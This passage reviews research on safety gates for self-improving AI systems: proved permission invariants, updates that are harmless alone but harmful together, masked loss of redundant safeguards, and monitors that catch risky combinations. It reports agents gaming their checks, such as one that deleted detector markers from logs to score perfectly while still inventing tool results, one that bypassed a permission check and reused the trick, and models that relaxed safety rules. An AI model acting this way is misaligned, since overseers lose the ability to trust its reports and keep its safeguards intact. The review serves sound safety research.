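He then applied chaining to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Of 200 training steps, 158 fell inside the ball and were accepted. The other 42 went to a full safety check of ten adversarial prompts, and all 42 passed. In a second run with 50 prompts, the full check rejected 20 of the 49 steps it received, and the final model failed the check with a score of 0.98.

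Scrivens says that the verifier and its zero false acceptance rate don't depend on which safety check the developer uses. But if the gate were sound, the loop could not have started from a model that passed the check and ended with one that failed it. A likely weak point is that the design uses the share of prompts passed as the margin. That share changes in jumps, since a small shift in the weights can turn a refusal into an answer. Limiting how fast the model's outputs change therefore doesn't limit how fast its pass rate can fall.

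### Checking every state of a permission system

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to prove a property of the software around a model instead of its weights. In his open-source system, Antahkarana, a model proposes actions and a separate control layer decides whether to allow them. The control layer issues a single-use token for each action it allows. The central invariant, a rule that must hold in every state of the system, is that no action reaches the outside world without a valid token.

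To check the invariant, Soni built a simplified model of the control software. A program started from the model's initial state, listed every state that one step could lead to, and did the same for each new state until no more appeared. It found 291 states, and the invariant held in all of them. Unlike a test on a sample, this search covers every possible sequence of steps in the model. It is feasible because the model is small; the number of states can multiply with each added component.

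A faulty checker could report every model as safe, so Soni also tests the checker on deliberately broken ones. In one, an action can bypass the control layer, and the checker found the shortest route to a violation, which took four steps. It also found an eight-step route to an agent acting after a supervisor had stopped it, and a five-step route to a token being reused. The checker can therefore detect these three faults, though it could still miss others.

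Wang, Dorchen and Jin left open how to protect a gate from the system it evaluates. Soni's first self-improving version restricts the language in which the system can propose changes to its own policy. The language has terms for thresholds and blocked categories but none for the evaluation software, so the system can't write a proposal to change that software. A change that makes the policy stricter can take effect automatically if it passes the tests, but one that loosens it always needs human approval.

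A later version lets the system improve its own abilities, and its gate has 72 possible combinations of inputs. Soni checked all 72 and confirmed that the gate accepts a candidate only if the record shows a real gain on a fresh test and no failure in simulated attacks. The candidate must also have left the acceptance criteria unchanged, and the system must be able to reverse the change in one step. The model's confidence in its own answers doesn't count as a gain.

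In a run on real hardware, this gate let a small model adopt a strategy it had proposed, and accuracy on unseen questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that reduced accuracy. A single run can't show how often the gate would make mistakes.

The exhaustive check proves that the gate responds correctly to the recorded gain, but a test still has to measure that gain. If a candidate scored well by luck or had learned to exploit the test, the gate could follow its rules correctly and still accept it.

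### Where the guarantees stop

A proved property can be too narrow to prevent harm. Soni's invariant requires every action to have permission, but his model leaves out the learned scoring function that estimates how risky an action is. If that function rates a harmful action as harmless, the control layer may issue a token permitting it, and the action goes ahead without breaking the invariant.

The model may also differ from the real system. Soni replayed a million execution records through his model to check that it matched the system, but the records were synthetic, so they may lack faults that appear only in live use. Monitors also sample the running system, which he says narrows the gap between model and code but doesn't close it. A Gödel machine has the same weakness, because the axioms its proofs rely on may misdescribe its hardware or surroundings.

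Code outside the proof matters most when the model can attack it. Antahkarana signs its tokens with a secret key, so an agent that stole the key could issue its own permissions. In tests, Astra took control of a hardened operating system, the kind of software that would protect such a key. A proof about the control layer can't rule out this attack unless it also covers the system that protects the key.

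Nobody yet knows how to define some important properties precisely enough to prove them. A proof that a model is honest would need a precise definition of a lie, including what it means for a model to believe something and when a true but selective answer is misleading. Developers can instead prove a substitute property, such as one of Soni's rules, which requires the evidence for an answer to be external and cited. But a model could satisfy that rule by citing a genuine record and drawing a false conclusion from it.

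### The case for narrow proofs

Scrivens argues that a conditional proof is still better than a classifier. A classifier will always make some errors if its evidence overlaps, whereas researchers can test and improve an estimate of *L*. The distinction is fair, but the method is still far from practical for language models. By his own bounds, only about 3.5 training steps fit inside the safe ball for GPT-2, and 2.3 for a model the size of Qwen-7B. A loop would need a full safety check every few steps, and that check would bring back the errors of testing.

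Soni makes a stronger case, for software rules. He sees the narrow scope of his result as part of its value, because it makes clear exactly what holds and where. A rule that no action may happen without permission doesn't depend on the model being honest or well trained. The controls also added only 0.021 milliseconds to each request in his hardware test, about 0.008% of the total time. Over six further releases, his full test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and the original invariants passed every check unchanged. These are his own results, and he plans to invite outside attacks on the system.

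In one of his experiments, he made 432 attempts to trick an AI model into taking forbidden actions by hiding instructions in its input, and the controls blocked all of them. If the attempts were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the success rate of similar attacks below about 0.7%, so an attacker who could try 10,000 times might still succeed as many as 70 times. By contrast, the exhaustive check rules out any action without a token, as long as the real software matches the model that was checked. Developers could then focus their testing on whether the control layer permits the right actions.

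## Why can changes that are safe one by one be harmful together?

A gate that never accepted an unsafe change could still let a loop become dangerous, because two changes that are harmless alone can do harm when both are active. This is called a compositional failure. The risk budgets and most of the tests described so far apply to one change at a time. A budget that adds up a gate's errors does not cover this risk, because the gate's decision on each change may have been correct.

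### The smallest case

A coding agent that can read customer records but has no internet connection can't leak them, and neither can an agent that has a connection but no access to the records. An agent with both can send the records to a stranger.

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, reduces such cases to capabilities and rules. The smallest one has two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability *f*, and a rule that u₁ and u₂ together produce *f*. To find everything an agent can do, one computes the closure of its capabilities:

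1. Start a list with the capabilities the agent has.
2. Find every rule whose inputs are all on the list, and add its output.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new appears.

A set of capabilities is safe if its closure does not contain *f*. The rule never applies to u₁ alone, so u₁ is safe, and the same is true of u₂. When both are present, the rule adds *f*, so the combined set is unsafe. This example proves Spera's theorem that combining two safe sets does not always give a safe set. The two sets could also belong to two agents, which matters for incidents where many agents acted together.

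Changes that are safe one by one can be harmful together because a rule can require several capabilities at once. If every rule had a single input, anything the combined set could reach would already be reachable from one of its parts, so combining safe sets would always be safe. Testing every pair of capabilities isn't enough, because a rule with three inputs can produce a forbidden capability even when each pair is harmless. *Safety as Computation* (2026) gives a minimum of 2^(*k* − 1) − 1 pairs of sets that are safe separately but unsafe together for a rule with *k* inputs that produces a forbidden capability, one for each way to split the inputs into two groups. Three inputs give 3 such pairs, and ten inputs give 511.

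None of this is new mathematics, and Spera acknowledges that the link between his rules and Horn clauses (logical statements of the form "if all of these hold, then so does that") is classical. He claims that the exact match with Datalog, a rule language for databases, is new, as are the results that follow from it. Bérczi, Boros and colleagues (2020) note in *Unique key Horn functions* that researchers have long studied the same structure under different names in graph theory, machine learning, database theory and algebra. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and has a patent interest in the work, so his claims about its practical value deserve more caution than the theorem, which readers can quickly check for themselves.

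### How hard it is to find dangerous combinations

If a developer knows all the rules, checking one version of a system is quick because the time to compute a closure grows in proportion to the size of the rules. Spera also shows how to update earlier results after a change without recomputing everything.

A developer might also want to know which combinations to avoid. Spera calls an unsafe set minimal if removing any one member makes it safe. He claims that deciding whether a set is minimal is coNP-complete. If he is right, nobody knows a fast method for this problem, and most experts expect that none exists.

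The claim appears to be mistaken as stated. One can check a set of ten capabilities with eleven quick closure calculations, one for the full set and one for each of the ten subsets that leave out a single member. Smaller subsets don't need checking, because removing more capabilities can't bring *f* back.

The main difficulty is the number of minimal unsafe sets, which may be huge. If *f* requires 20 conditions and either of two capabilities can meet each one, there are 2²⁰ minimal sets, or more than a million. Bérczi and colleagues give an algorithm that lists minimal "keys", sets from which everything else follows, without a long wait between one and the next. Adding a rule that *f* leads to everything turns the minimal unsafe sets into keys, so the algorithm could list those too, but the list could still be too long to use. Bérczi and colleagues also show that finding the smallest key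 is at least as hard as finding the fewest members of a network who can set off a chain reaction through all of it, which is known to be difficult.

The bigger obstacle for an agent built on a language model is that nobody has the list of rules. A programmer can write down what a file tool and a network tool make possible together, but not every way a remembered fact might change how the language model interprets an instruction. Spera's model also assumes that losing a capability never makes a system more dangerous, so it leaves out harm from the gradual loss of overlapping safeguards.

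### Harmless updates that failed together

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for updates that are safe alone but harmful together in agents that update their own harness. In their example, an agent's rules let members of an authorized group use the stored bank accounts. One update to the agent's instructions adds Bob to the group, which is harmless while no account is stored. A separate update to the agent's memory adds a bank account, which is harmless while Bob is outside the group. With both updates active, Bob can use the account.

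The experiments used one fixed language model, Qwen3-32B, with published methods for updating an agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools. Nobody designed the updates to cause harm. For each user request and each pair of updates to different components, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with neither update, with only the first, with only the second, and with both.

A case was eligible only if the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and able to do the requested task. This rule excluded updates that were unsafe alone, since they would make the combined version unsafe without any interaction. Zhang and colleagues counted a failure when the version with both updates broke a safety rule that the original and both single-update versions had followed, and the run's records showed that the violation arose only with both updates active. They finalized the list of cases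 before looking at the combined results.

They also tested sets of three updates, which required eight versions of the agent for each request. They counted a failure as three-way only if the original agent, all three single updates and all three pairs had passed.

| Benchmark | Failures among eligible pairs | Failures among eligible sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
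| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few eligible sets to analyze |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

In 18 cases, a violation appeared only when three updates were combined, so testing each update alone and every pair would have missed it.

### What the failure rates mean

The rates differ so much partly because the benchmarks measure different things. In AgentDojo, all 60 requests were variants of one banking task, in which a user asks for a refund calculation. Zhang and colleagues paired one tool update with each of ten other updates (one to memory and nine to instructions), giving 60 × 10 × 1 = 600 cases. Because every case included the same tool update, a problem with that tool could account for many of the 22 failures. The eligibility rule also removed 443 of the 600 cases.

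Agent Security Bench was much broader, covering 47 ordinary tasks for ten kinds of agent in fields from law to aerospace. Each agent was given access to one tool with serious consequences, such as a controller that shuts systems down, and Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose wording might authorize its use. The lower failure rate in this benchmark may be closer to the rate for a varied workload. Agent-SafetyBench adds little, since a result of 2 in 11 is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 52%, even if the cases are independent.

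A language model can also behave differently when it runs the same task twice. Suppose an agent had a 1.5% chance of misusing the dangerous tool in any run, whatever other updates it had. Among 1,243 cases that had passed the earlier checks, about 19 would fail in the combined run even if the updates did not interact. The run records make this explanation less likely, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs that would rule it out.

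Other limits of the experiment could make the problem look smaller than it is. Each case used only one request, and a pair that passed with that request might fail with another. The results come from a single model of moderate size, and a more capable one might avoid some of these mistakes or find new ways to combine its tools. The experiment gives good evidence that such failures occur in ordinary updates. However, Zhang and colleagues say that they did not try to estimate how common the failures are in any deployed system, so developers cannot take a rate from the experiment for a risk budget.

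Agents reuse what they have learned, which helps explain these failures. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that gets past a permission check to finish a repair and saves the trick as a general skill. The agent can then use the skill in later tasks without seeing the circumstances of the original repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same text may be harmless in a single conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it becomes a rule in a workflow. Each step can look reasonable because the text has not changed, even though it can now combine with more things.

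### How quickly the combinations multiply

To check exhaustively, a developer would have to try every combination of stored items from different components. If an agent has ten memories, ten instructions and ten tools, there are three ways to choose two components, and each gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, or 300 pairs in all. Choosing one item from each of the three components gives another 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, which brings the total to 1,300.

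Each new item adds more combinations to check. A new memory can combine with any of the ten instructions, any of the ten tools, or any of the 100 instruction-tool pairs, which adds 120 combinations. With 100 items in each of the three components, there are 1,030,000 combinations, and one more item adds 10,200. A loop that accepted forty changes a night and kept them all would have 3,600 after 90 nights. If those were spread evenly over the three components, there would be about 1.7 billion combinations.

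Even these figures leave out combinations within one component. Zhang and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues on stored experiences that are harmless alone but together weaken an agent's safety, and Shang and colleagues on skills that reduce an agent's performance only in combination. Counting every pair and set of three among the original 30 items gives 4,495 combinations instead of 1,300.

Software testers faced this problem long before language models and developed combinatorial testing, which covers several combinations in each run. If a system has three components with ten versions each, 100 well-chosen runs can cover all 300 pairs of versions from different components, because each run covers three pairs. Covering all 1,000 three-way combinations still takes 1,000 runs. The method also assumes that a run uses everything installed in it, but agents often use only some of their installed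 memories and skills.

The risk from pairs of changes also grows faster than the risk from single changes. If a gate has a fixed error rate, the expected number of errors rises in proportion to the number of changes, but the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of changes. Suppose one pair in a million is harmful. A hundred accepted changes form 4,950 pairs, so the chance that any of them is harmful is at most about 0.5%. With 3,600 changes, there are about 6.5 million pairs, of which six or seven are harmful on average. The one-in-a-million rate is arbitrary, but at any fixed rate, a loop that looks safe in its first week may not stay safe for a year.

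### Why testing the whole system is not enough

Testing the complete new version instead of the change alone could catch these harmful combinations. Many loops already do this to some extent, because each candidate starts from the last accepted version. For example, if Bob joined the group last month, a test of today's memory update runs with Bob already in the group and could reveal the problem.

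Some research loops lack even this protection. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposes several edits each round, and the loop tests each one separately. An edit passes if it improves the score on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowers it on neither. The loop then merges the edits that passed, and in the published algorithm the merged version becomes the new baseline without its own acceptance test. The next round scores that version, but only to look for weaknesses and to set the score the next edits must beat. The final harness did better than the first in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, so merging usually worked for ability, but this result does not show whether merged edits are safe together.

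*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a looser design, which accepts any new version that runs. Its proposer reads one batch of records at a time, so it may not detect damage to other tasks until those tasks appear again in a later batch.

Testing the merged version would close the gap in *Self-Harness*, but only for interactions that the test triggers. Suppose an agent retrieves a certain memory in 2% of its jobs and a certain instruction matters in another 2%, independently. In 300 test runs, each would come up about six times. Both would come up in the same job only 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,500 jobs, so the chance that all 300 runs would miss the combination is about 89%. An agent doing 1,000 jobs a day would encounter the combination every two or three days. If the problem also required a third item with the same frequency, it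 would occur about once in 125 days, and a developer would be very unlikely to see it in a test.

Real requests are not independent in this way. For example, the memory and the instruction may both concern payments. They would then come up together more often, and tests about payments would reveal the problem sooner. A good tester can use such connections to choose tasks, but only after suspecting that the two might interact.

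Some loops check whether the test used the change. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), the developing agent writes down its acceptance conditions before testing a new harness, including that the records must show the edit took effect, for example that the model received the new text or the program ran the new code. A developer could apply the same check to pairs of changes, counting a clean result as evidence about a pair only if both changes were active in the same run. This would show how few combinations the test had covered, though it would not reduce the number of possible combinations.

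Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with SHE, which retests the whole harness for safety and usefulness. On AgentDojo, SHE reduced the failures from 22 to 6 but required 1,200 extra test runs per update. On Agent Security Bench, 5 of the 19 failures remained. Testing the whole system is well worth doing, but it missed more than a quarter of the failures on these benchmarks.

### Watching for combinations as they happen

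Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that watches for combinations as they occur instead of trying to predict them all in testing. It uses a map of the harness. Each memory, instruction, skill or tool is a point on the map, and each interaction is a link between two or more points from different components. When an update adds a point, a program searches up to three steps away from it and proposes new links. A smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, then removes links that seem implausible.

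While the agent works, the monitor records which points are active. When all the points of a link are active in preparation for the same action, the monitor runs a safety check before the action takes effect and blocks the action if the check fails. In Bob's case, a request that used both the group list and the account would trigger a check if the map contained the link, but using either one alone would not.

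| Safety mechanism | AgentDojo (157 cases) | Agent-SafetyBench (11) | Agent Security Bench (1,243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 failures | 2 | 19 |
| Selective retesting (HarnessLens) | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Retesting the whole harness (SHE) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Monitoring mapped interactions | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Checking every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the monitor, at most 1.27% of eligible cases on any benchmark still ended in a failure. The monitor checked 20.1% to 33.6% of the agent's actions, depending on the benchmark. This added 20 to 33 seconds to each task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. On AgentDojo, searching three steps away on the map left 2 failures, and searching only two steps away left 4. Searching four steps away still left 2 failures and raised the share of checked actions to 47.6%.

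These results depend on an unusually good safety check. The map determines when the monitor runs a check, but the check itself used each benchmark's own definition of a violation, which was also the standard for counting failures. In real use, a developer has no such definition to check against. On AgentDojo, the monitor stopped 20 of the 22 failures. If a realistic check had missed a fifth of those 20, six failures would have remained, as many as with SHE. The map can also leave out a link, in which case the monitor won't check that combination at all.

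Agents using the monitor completed between 54.5% and 63.3% of the eligible tasks, slightly more than agents whose every action was checked. Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for agents with no safety mechanism, so it isn't clear how many good actions the monitor blocked.

When an action is blocked, the developer still has to decide what to repair. In a compositional failure, the latest update may be a good one, and rolling it back may not fix the problem. If the developer deletes the bank account from memory but leaves Bob in the group, the next account the agent stores will cause the same problem. The agent may also have copied details of the account into a skill or a summary, and deleting the original memory would not remove those copies. Chen, Feng and their collaborators surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair such copies.

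### What engineers learned from older systems

Telephone engineers met the same problem when they added features to their networks, and called it feature interaction. Suppose Alice blocks all calls from her phone to Carol's number, while Bob forwards his incoming calls to Carol. Both features work as intended, but when Alice dials Bob, she reaches Carol. Zhang and colleagues trace their problem to research on feature interaction and on architectural mismatch, a related problem in which sound software components fail together because their designers made different assumptions.

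Assume-guarantee reasoning makes such assumptions explicit by giving each component a contract that states what it relies on and what it will do in return. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), for example, a refund agent assumes that another service provides valid information about what the company has authorized, and guarantees that it will issue refunds only within that authorization. Engineers can check the components separately and still draw a conclusion about the whole system if each component's assumptions are covered by other components' guarantees and don't simply justify one another in a circle.

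In Bob's case, the memory's contract might assume that everyone in the authorized group may use every stored account. A gate with a record of this assumption would have to check it again when an update added Bob to the group, even though the update did not change the memory. An ordinary test of the update would not show that this check was needed.

Someone has to write the assumption down, however, and the most important failures may come from assumptions that nobody noticed. There is also no guarantee that a language model will always follow its instructions, so *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* checks the agent's tool calls against contracts while it runs. Spera adds that contracts normally apply to a fixed set of components, but an agent that gains capabilities keeps changing what needs to be checked. In an improvement loop, every accepted update could require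 checking the contracts of every component that depends on it.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and can't be established by showing that each part is reliable. One accident she discusses is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The most likely explanation is that unfolding the legs produced a brief signal that the software registered as a landing, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software had both behaved as designed, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

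In Leveson's method, developers first identify the outcomes to prevent, then work out what would keep the whole system from reaching them. For the bank account, the outcome to prevent is someone getting access without the owner's permission. The banking tool could check every request against a list of permitted users that the agent can't edit. This check would stop Bob whichever memories and instructions had led to the request, so the developer would not need to find the dangerous combination beforehand.

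Soni's permission rule works the same way, because it applies to every action regardless of what the model has learned. It also shows that, to prevent compositional failure, a proof must cover the complete new version, since proving that one edited component is safe leaves the Bob problem unsolved. A proof of this kind covers all the combinations in the new version, at least for the property in the specification.

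## Can a loop lose its safeguards while every gate reports no harm?

A loop can become dangerous by removing safeguards, and a gate that tests every new version for harm may miss this. Developers often guard against a serious harm with several overlapping rules, so that if one fails, another still prevents it. As long as one of them works, deleting another changes almost nothing that a test can measure. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, call such a deletion masked. A loop can accept masked deletions until only one safeguard is left, while every test along the way shows a safe system.

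### Four rules against using someone else's login

So and colleagues studied an assistant in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and users. The assistant keeps notes with login details for several apps. In some tasks the researchers set a trap, in which the note for the app that the assistant needs holds another user's working login. The task never requires that login. A program counts the run as harmful if the assistant goes on to use the other person's account. Four written rules in the harness guard against this:

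- Owner label: every note begins with the name of the user it belongs to.
- Match check: the assistant looks up its own user's login details and uses a noted login only if it matches them.
- Account check: after logging in, the assistant checks that the account belongs to the person who made the request.
- General warning: the assistant must use only that person's login details and never act on anyone else's account.

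The researchers measured harm for all 16 combinations of these rules, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model. They called a combination protected if at most 5% of trap runs ended in harm. The margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would leave the system unprotected.

| Rules in place | Harmful runs | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 2 |
| All except the owner label | 0.8% | 1 |
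| Owner label only | 0% | 1 |
| Match check only | 0.8% | 1 |
| Account check and general warning | 5.8% | 0 |
| General warning only | 16.7% | 0 |
| Account check only | 41.7% | 0 |
| None | 69.2% | 0 |

With all four rules in place, no single deletion raises the harm rate above 0.8%. Deleting both the owner label and the match check raises it to 5.8%, so the margin is two deletions. A harness with only the owner label has a margin of one deletion. Both harnesses have a harm rate of 0% before anything is deleted, so a test that leaves the rules in place can't distinguish them.

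The starting margin of 2 is borderline, because 5.8% is barely over the limit. The program also counts the account check as misuse, since the assistant has to look at the other person's account to carry it out. If the check isn't counted as misuse, it is enough on its own and the starting margin is 3. According to So and colleagues, this doesn't change their conclusions.

### Why a harm test misses a masked deletion

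If the harness is still protected after a deletion, at most 5% of its trap runs end in harm, so the new version can do harm where the old one did not in at most 5% of trap tasks. A typical batch in the study had 40 tasks, about four of them traps, so the chance of seeing any new harm in a batch was at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

The measured rates were lower. Deletions that left the harness protected caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks on average, which a test with four traps would detect about 6% of the time. Deletions that left it unprotected caused new harm in 42.2%, which the same test would detect about 89% of the time. A small harm test is therefore fairly good at catching the deletion that leaves the harness unprotected, but it usually misses the ones before it.

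Adding more trap tasks would help only a little. If a new version introduces harm at a rate of 0.8%, it takes about 200 trap tasks to have an 80% chance of catching it. Even then, the test would measure how much harm the version does now, not how many more rules it could lose before it does more harm.

### Deletions that pass by luck

To test how gates handle such deletions, So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. Some loops used AppWorld and others OpsSim, a simulated operations service where an agent clears out old cache and lock entries. The traps in OpsSim are notes suggesting a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. OpsSim has four rules of its own, including one that requires the agent to ask the owner before deleting anything.

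In 393 of the loops, the researchers planted the changes. In each round they proposed deleting one of the remaining rules, chosen at random, and the gate accepted or rejected the deletion. In the other 18 loops, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Most loops ran for eight rounds, and the main comparisons used six loops per gate.

The greedy gate, which accepts any version that solves more tasks in the batch, left five of six AppWorld loops unprotected, four of them with no rules left. The deletions passed largely by luck. An edit that changed nothing would have passed 36% of the time, compared with 63% for masked deletions. The apparent gains disappeared on new tasks, where the final harnesses solved 35.8% of ordinary tasks and the original solved 40%.

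Gates that checked only task success accepted 32 deletions that left the AppWorld harness protected. The batches used for those decisions contained 114 trap tasks, none of which showed new harm, so the harm results would have given no warning.

A paired significance test, which requires strong evidence that the new version solves more tasks, left none of its six loops unprotected. It accepted only 2 of 42 masked deletions, but it protects the rules by rejecting nearly everything. An edit that truly raised success by 7.5 percentage points would pass only 8% of the time. The remaining errors also add up, and So and colleagues project that, if the gate's acceptance rates stayed the same, a loop using it would have a 19% chance of being unprotected by round 64 and a 77% chance by round 200.

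### Why more test data made things worse

The significance test failed when the safeguards got in the way of the work. In one version of OpsSim, the agent had only three steps to finish a task, and following the rules used up those steps. It solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four rules and 100% with none. Deleting a rule was therefore a real improvement by the gate's measure, and 7 of 12 loops with the significance test ended unprotected.

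Next, So and colleagues varied how much a single rule reduced the agent's success. They gave the agent a fourth step, so that following the rules no longer reduced its success, and then had the owner fail to reply in some tasks. The agent could not finish those tasks while it had to ask first, so only the confirmation rule reduced its success. The table gives the number of loops, out of six, that the significance test left unprotected.

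| Success lost to the rule | 20 tasks per decision | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | not run | 0 | 5 |
| 8 points | not run | 1 | 5 |
| 15 points | 0 | 6 | not run |
| 32 points | not run | 4 | not run |

When the rule lowered the score by 15 points, all six harnesses kept it if the gate decided on 20 tasks, and all six lost it if the gate decided on 40. Like SAGE, the gate's test counts only the tasks where the two versions differ. Here those are the tasks with a silent owner, which only the version without the rule can finish. Five wins in a row would happen by chance 1 time in 32, or about 3%, which is under the test's 5% limit, while four would happen about 6% of the time. The gate therefore deletes the rule once a batch contains at least five tasks with a silent owner.

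If 15% of tasks have a silent owner, a batch of 20 contains three such tasks on average and has about a 17% chance of containing five or more. A batch of 40 contains six on average and has about a 74% chance of containing five or more. The larger batch makes the test better at detecting a real gain in success, and deleting this rule does produce such a gain. The test doesn't count harm, so any harm from the deletion doesn't affect the result.

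The difference between 20 and 40 tasks may be smaller than it looks, because a simulation the researchers had fixed in advance predicted that about two of the six 20-task loops would fail. The 120-task results are weaker evidence because those batches repeated tasks from a pool of only 60 ordinary ones. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 decisions to delete a rule.

Also measuring harm helps protect a rule like this one, because the rule was the main barrier and losing it exposed the system. In the three-step version, So and colleagues made half the tasks traps and tried a greedy gate that also rejected a deletion if new harm appeared in the batch. All six loops stayed protected, but the gate still accepted all 17 masked deletions that came up, so the harnesses kept losing their spare safeguards.

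### From lost margin to real harm

One AppWorld loop shows that this loss can lead to misused logins. Its gate also rejected any deletion with new harm in the batch, but it accepted the deletion of the account check, then the owner label, then the general warning, and the margin fell from 2 to 1. With only the match check left, the assistant misused a login in 2.5% of trap runs (1 of 40). Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, misused one in 57.5% (23 of 40) with the same harness. With all four original rules, neither model misused a login in any run.

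The rules that protect one model may not protect another. Either the owner label or the match check could protect DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the owner label. Across the final harnesses, Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 200 runs when the label and at least one other rule remained, in 9 of 40 with the label alone, and in 89 of 200 without the label.

An operator could cause this kind of failure by moving a finished harness to a cheaper model without retesting it. The danger is probably smaller than the size of the effect suggests, though. Few operators would choose Qwen3-30B for this work, since it solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, and two stronger models misused logins in at most 5% of runs with the same harness.

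Other limits make it hard to apply the numbers elsewhere. Before the relevant tests, So and colleagues made 177 predictions, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 came out as predicted. None of the misses reversed a claim, but the explanation based on luck came only after an earlier prediction had failed to replicate. The researchers also warn that they designed the study to show how gates respond to deletions, not to estimate how often real systems lose safeguards this way.

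Losing some safeguards may not matter, because a model may avoid the harm without being told to. The researchers deleted the rule that a customer service agent in a simulated shop must ask before changing anything, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes.

### Rules that stay in place but stop working

When a language model wrote the edits, it usually rewrote checks so that they took less work, and rarely deleted a whole rule. Seven of the ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check. One proposed rewording told the assistant to check the account only if it already doubted who owned the note. With this as the only rule, the harm rate was 63%, compared with 38% for the original account check.

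Harm can also come from text that nobody thinks of as a safeguard. When So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, three times on the AppWorld harness, all three final versions kept the login rules word for word. In two of them, GEPA had turned the notes template into an instruction to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules and did no harm, but Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one version and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. These counts are too small to estimate a rate.

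A gate that only checked whether the rules were still there would have passed both versions. *Gate presence is not a safety invariant*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kumar, Talreja and Jha, also warns that an agent that edits its own harness may leave a safety gate in place but change what it does. According to So and colleagues, the proposed remedy is a "semantic floor", which tests whether the edited gate still behaves like a reference version.

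Such a test would detect a gate that no longer blocks anything, but it would miss a masked deletion, which doesn't change behavior. So et al. projected the effect of a floor that requires every new version to stay protected. In the projection, no loop became unprotected, but the average margin fell from 2 to about 1 within eight rounds.

### An agent that disabled its own detector

In all these cases the harm test itself still worked. A loop can also damage the test, as happened in an experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The system is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It uses benchmark scores where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses proofs, and over 80 rounds it raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified tasks from 20% to 50%.

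The underlying model sometimes invented the results of tools it had never run, and in a separate experiment the researchers used the system to fix this fault. For example, the model might write that all the tests had passed without running them. To detect this, the harness put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool's output.

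One version of the agent got a perfect score after two edits by removing the markers from the log, although it had been told not to change them. The detector then found nothing because the model had no markers to imitate, but the model could still invent results. Another version scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, so a gate that picked the highest score would have chosen the first version.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent because the agent cheated more often when it could see the code. Hiding it was not enough, because the agent could still edit the code that produced the detector's evidence. Protecting a gate therefore also requires protecting its inputs, such as logs and test records, and the tools that write them.

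Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes and found no sign of malicious behavior. They suggest exploring a component that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) explains that a gate the agent can loosen or delete is just "another object of optimization". Soni's gate follows the same principle, since the loop can't edit it.

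### Safety that declines as performance improves

Loops can also lose safety in ways that a simple test would reveal if somebody ran it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents before and after they improved themselves. After one coding agent spent three rounds collecting lessons from its past work, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

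Another loop used scores on programming problems to improve the workflow of a group of agents over 20 rounds. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow looked harmless because it only made three attempts at each problem and picked the best, but the most complete answer to a harmful request tends to be the most harmful one.

The decline can be gradual or sudden. When models trained on tasks they had made up, safety fell slowly over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A customer service agent that learned from memory behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The refund is a good example of what Chen and colleagues warn about in a survey of such agents, that an update's usefulness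 does not mean it is approved for wider use.

These loops picked changes by performance and had no safety gate, so the results don't show that gates fail. Testing refusals after each round would probably have caught the largest drops. A gradual decline is harder to catch if the gate compares each version only with the previous one, and a sudden decline can do damage between scheduled tests. Gong and colleagues call the general pattern "safety-property erosion" and consider it an open question whether protections survive a long series of different updates.

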